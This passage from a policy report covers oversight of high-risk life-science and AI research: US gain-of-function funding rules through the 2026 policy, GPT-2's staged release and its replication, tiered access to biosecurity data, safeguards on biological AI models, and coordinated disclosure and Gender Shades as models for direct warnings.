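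In May 2024 the White House combined the DURC and pandemic policies. The new policy covered moderately virulent pathogens and removed the exemption for surveillance and vaccines, but dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible threat. Epstein considers that requirement the most important criterion and finds its removal hard to explain. Without it, an applicant could argue that the unknown future value of basic knowledge justifies almost any risk.

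### How many projects the rules affected

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", and on 7 May NIH withdrew its instructions for implementing the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already developed plans and procedures to comply with the policy.

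The table shows how many projects the main funding restrictions are known to have affected. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, gave the figures in the first row to the *New York Times* in 2017.

| Restriction | Projects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014–2017 | 21 | All halted at first; NIH later exempted ten |
| Framework of 2017 | 4 | Two approved with changes, one funded without its riskiest part, one refused |
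| Executive order of 2025 | More than 40 | Suspended |

Reviewers under the 2017 framework changed or refused all four projects they saw. Nishi and colleagues found resubmissions of AI papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics, and about 17% of these had substantive changes. The comparison is loose, because officials had picked out the four projects as exceptionally risky. The officials could also refuse to fund the projects, two of which were already frozen, so the scientists had a strong reason to accept changes.

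However, four projects in seven years is very few, and Epstein reports that the number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, 63 of 361 respondents said their institution did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, the category the framework covered. Some of the 63 may work at the same institution. A funding condition still depends on someone recognising that it applies, and Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the category or most of this research never reached the reviewers.

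Under the 2025 order, NIH told grant holders in June to check their own projects for dangerous gain-of-function work by the end of the month. It also asked staff at its infectious-disease institute for a list of projects that might meet the definition. The staff identified some, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called removing them inappropriate and said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

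The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Critics thought tuberculosis was an odd target for a rule about catastrophic risk because, although it kills many people, it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, NIH also halted some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens.

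### The July 2026 policy

The current rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaces the earlier DURC and pandemic policies. The government will no longer fund work on a biological agent that aims for any of the outcomes below, produces one, or carries a "substantial risk" of producing one, if the work could also do serious harm to society:

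- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; or
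- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The government also won't fund research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes may still receive money after review. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. A single national body then reviews any such proposal that an agency is considering for funding, normally within 90 days. The body's members must include specialists in law enforcement and national security as well as biology, which partly answers Lev and Samimian-Darash's objection. The body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered.

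Scientists who break the rules, or fail to recognise and report dangerous results, can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, as can their institutions. Compliance also counts as material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a false statement about it could lead to a lawsuit for several times the money involved.

The rules for publication are much weaker. Under the policy, authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter if a journal asks, but journals only "should consider" setting up review procedures. Scientists may also have to warn publishers before submitting a paper if their agreed risk-reduction plan requires it. The funding conditions therefore help warnings reach editors, who can still ignore them.

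The policy is dated 20 July 2026, though the White House released it on 28 July. Counting from the earlier date gives these deadlines.

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the national review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to institutions, and the government lists foreign entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up their committees, and agencies add the new terms to awards |

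The suspended projects have to wait for both the guidance and the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates, still listed these projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. By then, some scientists had waited well over a year to learn whether the government considered their work dangerous.

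### The dispute over the ban

Critics object mainly to the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to deter all kinds of infectious-disease research.

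The policy's wording gives some grounds for concern. A project with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome falls under the ban, whereas one that "could potentially" have that outcome can go to review. The policy defines potential as a non-trivial likelihood but does not define a substantial risk. Some of the listed outcomes are also common in ordinary research. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test vaccines, which changes the range of species it can infect. Whether the government may fund the work then depends on whether it could have "significant negative societal consequences", a phrase that covers harm to health, farming, trade, national security or the environment, and even hazardous information.

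Vague rules with heavy penalties encourage people to avoid any work that might break them. A university could lose its federal life-science funding for years if it wrongly approves a project, but loses only the project if it wrongly discourages one. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, one of the society's officers said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

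Supporters can reply that case-by-case review has rarely stopped anything, much as Rappert observed of journals. A ban means nobody has to prove that each project is dangerous when a mistake could start a pandemic. The government adds that its policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defences against biological weapons, and that reviewers can finish urgent cases within 30 days. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, points out that the rules now depend on the possible consequences of research instead of a short list of pathogens. That closes a gap, because a scientist could make an unlisted organism dangerous.

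The case for a ban is strongest for a narrow class of experiments that nearly everyone can identify in advance. This policy covers a much wider class and lets officials decide which experiments it includes. The suspension of so many tuberculosis projects suggests that the critics' fears are realistic, but those projects were stopped under the 2025 order, before the new review body existed. If that body quickly lets the low-risk projects resume, the lasting damage may be modest.

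NIH is also rewriting the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed extending them from genetic engineering to nearly all laboratory research with biological hazards to people, including natural pathogens. A committee could let one or more of its members approve some lower-risk work, which it cannot do now, and the guidelines would no longer cover genetically modified plants. NIH was still considering the draft in November, after comments had closed. Unlike the ban, this proposal is mostly about how scientists work, and it would reduce paperwork for safer experiments.

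### Less research and safer research

A funding rule can reduce accidents by stopping experiments or by making them safer. These effects are easy to confuse, because either would lower the total number of accidents. It also matters which experiments stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 projects each have a 9% chance of a serious accident in a year and the other 90 each have a 0.1% chance. The expected number of accidents is

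10 × 0.09 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.99

Suspending 40 of the safer projects would reduce this only to 0.95. Suspending the ten riskiest would reduce it to 0.09. Improving containment until each of those ten had a risk of at most 0.1% would achieve the same reduction to within 0.01, with no loss of research. Counting suspended projects does not distinguish between these cases.

The best-known evidence on research output concerns select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers especially dangerous, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. After the attacks of 2001, new laws required laboratories to register before possessing these agents and required people with access to them to pass a security check. These rules apply no matter who funds the research, and breaking them can be a crime. The 2026 policy leaves them in force.

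Dias and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, examined publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, for comparison. After 2002, the numbers of papers and authors rose and more new authors entered the field, although many scientists had expected it to shrink. More organisations worked together, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions.

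American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola than before, but fewer on anthrax in studies that did not need live, virulent bacteria. Authors also joined and left select-agent research at a higher rate than they joined and left *Klebsiella* research. The largest change was that each million dollars of US funding produced between a half and a fifth as many papers as before.

The laws coincided with a huge increase in biodefence spending, which probably explains why output grew despite them. The spending may also explain part of the fall in papers per dollar, since new laboratories are expensive and take years to produce results. The study therefore shows that a field can grow under strict rules if it gets enough funding. It does not separate the cost of compliance from the cost of rapid expansion, and paper counts do not measure whether laboratories became safer.

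The accidents of 2014 show that regulation did not eliminate serious lapses, even at the government's own laboratories. The rules may still have reduced them, but nobody knows how many there would have been otherwise. A fair test would compare the number of accidents per project or per hour of laboratory work before and after a rule took effect. It would also have to account for better reporting, which can raise the number of recorded accidents even as a laboratory becomes more careful.

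NIH's draft could make such studies easier. Outsiders must currently request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The draft would require institutions to use a standard template and post every report on a public website, including minor ones that they no longer had to send to NIH. Researchers would still need to find out how much work each laboratory did.

### What funding conditions miss

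The most obvious gap in these conditions is privately funded research. In 2022 Boston University faced criticism over an experiment with a modified Covid-19 virus. Its officials said the federal rules did not apply because the study was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy narrows this gap by requiring institutions with federal life-science funding to check all their research and to report privately funded work of concern every year. It does not ban that work, and institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that a ban for everyone would need a new law.

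NIH's draft on ordinary biosafety goes further and would apply to all covered research at any institution that receives NIH money, even projects funded by someone else. A large university could hardly avoid this, but a company could by taking no NIH money.

The United States has less control over research in other countries. It can refuse to fund foreign research, and the new policy requires foreign recipients to meet American safety standards, but it cannot stop another government from paying for the same experiment. If a ban moves a project to a less careful laboratory, there is less American research and the world may be no safer. We could not detect this from the number of suspended grants or a fall in American papers.

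Some dangers of an experiment become apparent only in its results. Scientists have objected that they cannot predict an outcome, and that they would not need to run the experiment if they could. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have been allowed. Reviewers need only judge what is reasonably likely, but they will sometimes be wrong.

Funders can prepare for unexpected results by writing a condition for stopping work into the grant. NIH did this when it funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. If a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, the scientists had to stop and report it. This was much more precise than a general caution, but NIH relied on the grant holder to report the results. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had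 not promptly reported that mice infected with one modified virus became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this and said it had reported the result in 2018.

The 2026 policy has a general version of this condition. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The deadline is clear, but scientists also face penalties if they miss something. The rule could encourage prompt reports, or discourage scientists from running the tests that would reveal a problem.

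### What AI research has and lacks

Life-science oversight works partly because much risky research depends on one funder. NIH funds most of the research that the 2024 policy covered, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. AI research has no equivalent funder. Public agencies support many academic projects and could require a risk review before releasing funds, as Stanford does with its Ethics and Society Review. But private companies build the most capable models with their own and their investors' money, so a condition on public grants would not apply to them. It would mainly affect university researchers, who often build on models that companies have already released.

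Another difference is that some life-science work requires a licensed facility. A laboratory must register before it can keep Ebola virus, so inspectors know where to go. Most AI research requires no licence, and a developer can rent computing power from a cloud provider. Training the largest models does require huge data centres, which are few and hard to hide, so a government could inspect or license them. But this would not cover the many builders who modify an existing model on much smaller machines.

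AI also has fewer materials that a supplier can control. Biologists need physical samples or synthetic DNA. By 13 July 2027, NIH will require the institutions it funds to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, whose export the United States restricts. The need for chips limits who can train a large model, but has much less effect on who can use one after release, because people can copy its weights at almost no cost. Pathogens multiply too, but growing and handling them takes a laboratory and some skill.

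Some research belongs to both AI and biology, and the 2026 policy treats its computational and laboratory parts differently. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban, even if it uses software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House has promised only to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. A team could therefore publish an AI tool for designing viruses without review under the policy, but a federally funded laboratory that planned to make one of those viruses would have to assess the work under it.

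## Withholding details and limiting access

Developers of AI tools for biology can mostly decide who may use their tools. Some researchers who worry about misuse withhold something a builder would need, such as a model's weights, its training data or the details of an experiment, rather than rely on readers to heed a warning.

| Form | What the author does | What a builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Publishes later, or in stages | Wait, or reproduce the work |
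| Partial release | Publishes the findings without the code, data or weights | Try to recreate the missing parts |
| Access on application | Gives the material to approved people, usually under an agreement | Apply, and explain what they plan to do |
| Access through a service | Keeps the model and lets people send it requests | Use the model within limits, as long as the author allows it |

A restriction, unlike a caveat, affects even builders who never read it, but it lasts only while the author has the only copy. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion first offered it as an online service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

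### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI was concerned about people using the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the larger versions over the next nine months.

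| Release in 2019 | Parameters (values the model learns in training) | What OpenAI published or reported with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The reasons for withholding the rest |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A model agreement for sharing unreleased models with other organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector, and a finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

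OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) points out that OpenAI's argument depended on the scale of possible abuse, but that OpenAI gave no obvious estimate of it. Readers therefore could not easily judge whether the danger justified the delay.

The announcement did influence some other developers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that the software company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, had explicitly adopted staged releases. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than exists for most written caveats, though these developers may have been cautious already.

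The announcement also gave people a reason to copy the model. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to show that withholding it was futile. They had no experience with language models, but trained a full-size version using about $50,000 worth of computing power, which Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that many others could do the same and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. They released their model between OpenAI's August release and its final one. They had adapted code that Grover's developers had published, so Grover's partial release made it easier to get around OpenAI's delay.

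By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public full-size model. The delay therefore lasted six months partly because other developers also kept their models private. Some may have agreed with OpenAI, while others may have wanted to protect commercial work.

OpenAI used the time to commission research. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the second-smallest version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said the small final increase made it more willing to release the largest version. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company considered too low for the detector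 to be used alone. By then, however, other developers had released larger models, so withholding this one any longer would have achieved little.

Nobody can say how much misuse the delay prevented. OpenAI mainly monitored public forums, where it was unlikely to see what governments or skilled criminals were doing, and it had no comparable immediate release to measure against. In 2024 Jack Clark, who had worked on the original decision, wrote that people have a poor record of predicting when AI risks will arrive and how severe they will be. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes this and adds that training a comparable model from scratch by then cost about $20. On those figures, the cost had fallen by a factor of 2,500 in five years, so even a successful delay would have prevented misuse for only a limited time.

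### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, also tried to copy the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to release his version on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released. On 6 June he posted a long defence of his plan and asked readers to argue with him, but he dropped the plan a week later.

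Neither OpenAI's public reasons nor an hour's conversation with three of its staff persuaded Leahy, although he found the staff respectful and learned more about the possible dangers. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum discussion that quotes his posts at length, he changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leahy still stood by most of his earlier arguments about GPT-2, but he now thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

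The conversations seem to have persuaded Leahy where the announcement could not, because he could raise objections and hear replies. But he was an unusually receptive builder, and he gave up little because his model was much worse than OpenAI's. On one standard test, where lower scores are better, it scored 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63. In *Addendum*, he explained that he had learned this with OpenAI's help and that the model might still be a useful shortcut for someone building a better one. One forum commenter suspected that embarrassment and attention from respected people had influenced him more than the arguments.

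The Brown students tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators and got no answer. A conversation might not have stopped them anyway, because they wanted technical details and disagreed with the delay in principle. Approaching every builder personally would also be hard. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy had raised the matter only in private.

### Warnings that advertise a danger

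An announcement like OpenAI's may also show people with harmful aims where to look. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an attention hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). It can arise even when the information is already public, because someone planning an attack has many ideas to choose from and may not know which are promising.

The best-known evidence is an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul and published part of it in 2004. Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were easy to make.

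Such direct testimony that public warnings attracted a terrorist's interest is rare, but this is a single remark. Zawahiri was arguing for developing these weapons, so he had a reason to emphasise how much his enemies feared them. The warnings he had in mind more likely came from officials and journalists than from caveats in scientific papers. Interest also did not give al-Qaeda the ability to act, and it is not known to have carried out a biological attack.

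Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 on public forums and attributed this to media attention after the model's announcement. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and participants showed little technical understanding. But OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 model alongside its warning, so the model itself may have prompted some of the discussion.

Both cases make an attention hazard plausible, but neither shows that a written caveat has led to an attack. The risk should be greatest for a specific warning about a danger most people have overlooked. The vague warnings in many model cards give an attacker no new ideas. Authors can also announce a danger while withholding most of the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026.

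### When publication helps defenders more

The Brown students compared GPT-2 to a software flaw, which researchers usually make public after giving the software's maker a short time to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether this comparison holds for AI research.

Shevlane and Dafoe's two main questions about attackers are whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people want to misuse a technique. Ten could discover it themselves, and publishing a paper would help another 50 apply it. Releasing code that 300 more could run would raise the number helped to 350. Releasing the weights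 would also help people who can run a model but cannot afford to train one. The main argument for partial release is that withholding code or weights avoids helping these additional people.

The same two questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. These factors favor defenders when the flaw is in software, because a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and automatic updates distribute it.

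Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no update can easily change that. Software might detect artificial voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and raising many false alarms. The defenders may also be large technology companies, which are the most likely to have discovered the result without the paper.

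They tentatively conclude that publication does more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI research, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They argue from general features of the field and did not measure any case. Their argument covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publishing, which could outweigh the harm.

Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Leahy had reached much the same view. The rule does not fully answer the Brown students' case, though, because they also argued that attackers could build the model themselves.

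### Tiered access to a study of DNA screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported that this software had missed many AI-designed variants of toxins. The researchers kept the work confidential until the companies had improved their software. Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria favour disclosure in this case, because a few companies could install a fix.

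The researchers still worried that their data and methods could help an attacker. *Science* rejected their first manuscript because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The journal accepted a later version with an arrangement to give approved scientists the missing material.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard, and controls access to them. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft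 gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely.

In 2012, US advisers gave up on redacting the H5N1 papers partly because nobody wanted to run a system like this, so IBBIS has filled a gap. But there appear to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many the committee has approved or refused, or how long the process takes. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the system lets legitimate researchers reproduce the study or mainly served to convince the journal that they could. IBBIS could publish these numbers without revealing anything hazardous.

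### Safeguards on biological AI models

Developers of AI models for biology rarely restrict them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models from September 2024 onwards, including general-purpose language models that can help with biology.

| Feature | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard against misuse | 3.2% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
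| Available only through a programming interface | 3.8% |
| Weights available to download | 23% |
| Training data available | 46% |
| Code for running the model available | 58% |

Safeguards here include filtering dangerous sequences out of the training data, blocking harmful outputs and limiting who can use the model. Of the leading general-purpose language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the more specialised models, which works out to only about 17 specialised models. The leading models account for over half of all the models with safeguards.

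These figures don't show how many dangerous models lack protection, because many biological models have little potential for misuse and may need no safeguards. A language model extracted most of the data from papers, and although people checked every safeguard it identified, it may have missed others. Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work. It removed the safeguard details from its public database and gives them only to people who apply with a legitimate reason.

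More than three-quarters of the models did not have downloadable weights. Caution probably explains little of this, since few developers documented any risk assessment. Many academics may just not have got round to sharing their weights.

A service gives a developer more control, because the service can refuse individual requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested how often language models refuse dangerous questions about biology. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and every open model (one with downloadable weights) refused less than half of the questions. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open ones in capability. If so, a strict service delays access to a given level of capability by a few months, unless developers of open models become more cautious too.

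Some developers now require customers to apply for access to a service. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* limits customers to the biology research in their approved application and treats false information as a breach of contract. OpenAI therefore has a statement of each builder's plans, which a model card never provides. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes matching access to each tool's level of risk. Early in 2026, Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote that the organisation's next steps were to define the risk levels and help build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

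### What withholding costs

Missing details make a result harder to replicate. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his model performed far worse, partly because he did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained its model. The Brown students could not tell whether they had filtered their data the same way OpenAI had. When a replication fails and details are missing, it is hard to tell whether the original result was wrong.

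Other people may also replace what an author withholds. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training data, so the Brown students built a substitute, OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenWebText was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month. OpenAI's decision made extra work for others but did not keep similar data out of circulation for long.

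Restrictions tend to favour people with connections. OpenAI gave four research partners, all American institutions, early access to the larger GPT-2 models after what Solaiman and colleagues call "extensive negotiation". A small laboratory abroad would have struggled to get the same terms. Even a simple application takes time. Biohub warns in its *Request for Research Access* that approving work with restricted keywords or sequences on its platform may take up to 30 days. NTI therefore wants managed access to balance security with fairness to legitimate users.

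Limiting access also burdens authors. Publishing a model's weights on a public site costs little, and universities increasingly give academics credit for it. Running a service or reviewing applications requires staff for as long as anyone wants access. Microsoft was able to endow IBBIS to do this for one study, but universities produce most of the biological models in Epoch AI's database, and few of their laboratories could pay for a similar arrangement.

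## Warnings sent directly to those who can act

Researchers who write a caveat rarely know who will read it. Someone who sees a danger can instead warn the person, company or agency able to remove it. Buck Shlegeris, for example, warned a student who planned to release a copy of GPT-2, and the student later dropped the plan. The recipient is less likely to miss a direct warning, and the sender can ask what they did about it. In the four cases below, at least some recipients later changed their behavior.

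| Warning | Sender | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Security researchers | The company or project that maintains the software | Release a fix before a set date |
| Gender Shades, 2018 | Two academic researchers | IBM, Microsoft and Megvii | Correct unequal error rates in face analysis |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Other scientists and their funders | Don't create or fund mirror bacteria |
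| Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government, then anyone who runs encrypted systems | Move to newer standards sooner |

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Researchers who find a security flaw in someone else's software usually follow a routine called coordinated disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
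2. The finder sets or negotiates a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes on many such reports, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90.
3. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and releases a fix, known as a patch.
4. The finder and the vendor publish a description so that users know to install the patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway.

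The deadline gives the vendor a reason to act that a model card never provides. Publishing an unpatched flaw exposes customers to attack and can lower the vendor's share price. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products.

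*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known measurement of how public disclosure affects patching. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. To illustrate with invented figures, if an undisclosed flaw had a 1% chance of getting a patch each day, the average wait would be 100 days. At 2.5% a day, it would be 40 days. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so it may matter who sends the warning.

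In a simpler analysis by Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones, which suggests the opposite. This may be because finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. Private reports would then get quicker patches even if publicity speeds up patching. Arora and colleagues accounted for severity, but disclosure wasn't random, so other differences between public and private flaws could have affected their result.

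Vendors may also patch faster because of their competitors. Arora, Forman and colleagues found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010) that a vendor's patching time depended on the other vendors that shared the flaw, including those in different markets.

From 2019 to 2021, Google's Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 93% of them by early 2022. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These vendors were not typical, since nearly two-thirds of the reports went to Microsoft, Apple and Google itself. The data also had no comparison group of flaws without a deadline, so the figures show that large vendors usually comply, but not how much the deadline contributes.

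A specific, urgent warning can reach the right company without reaching the people who need to act on it. In March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned organisations about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a popular tool for building websites, which already had a patch. Equifax, an American credit bureau, forwarded the warning to its staff, but its mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for installing the patch never received it. Attackers got in through the flaw that May and stole data on about 147 million people.

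Downstream builders often have to wait even longer, because they can't release their own fix for a flaw in a component until the component's vendor has released one. Since July 2025, Project Zero has therefore publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the details private, so that companies that build on the product can prepare.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

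In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries and found that all three systems made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

They treated these errors much like a security flaw. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper, which did not name them. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, after 190.

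Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| System | Named in 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
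| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so a difference-in-differences comparison is impossible. They may have been improving just as fast from a worse start, though this is unlikely for Amazon. IBM improved least of the three, by about 18 percentage points. To match that, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49% on darker-skinned women, which is roughly what guessing would give. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is more plausible.

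IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which also suggests that it influenced them. They would probably have updated their systems eventually, but perhaps without focusing on the group with the most errors. The audit also named several competitors, so each risked looking worse than the others if it did nothing.

The improvement was narrow. Gender Shades contained enough information for a company to rebuild the test, so the new systems may have done better on the test photographs than on other faces. IBM's reported error rate for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test was low, at 3.5%, partly because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 189 algorithms, mostly for matching faces to identities. Depending on the algorithm, false matches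 were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM also tried to improve its training data by collecting photographs from Flickr, whose users had not agreed to this use of their faces, so the warning about bias contributed to a new privacy problem.

These error rates are out of date. IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature for guessing a person's gender. No later audit seems to have repeated the comparison between named and unnamed companies, so the evidence that naming works still comes from five systems.

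A group of Amazon shareholders, citing Gender Shades, asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police forces, but it refused. In response to a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon argued that people's lives would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because someone might abuse it. It did not pause police use until June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when IBM and Microsoft made similar commitments. The shareholders wanted Amazon to give up customers, whereas the three companies in the original audit could comply by making their products more accurate, which customers wanted anyway.

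### The mirror life warning

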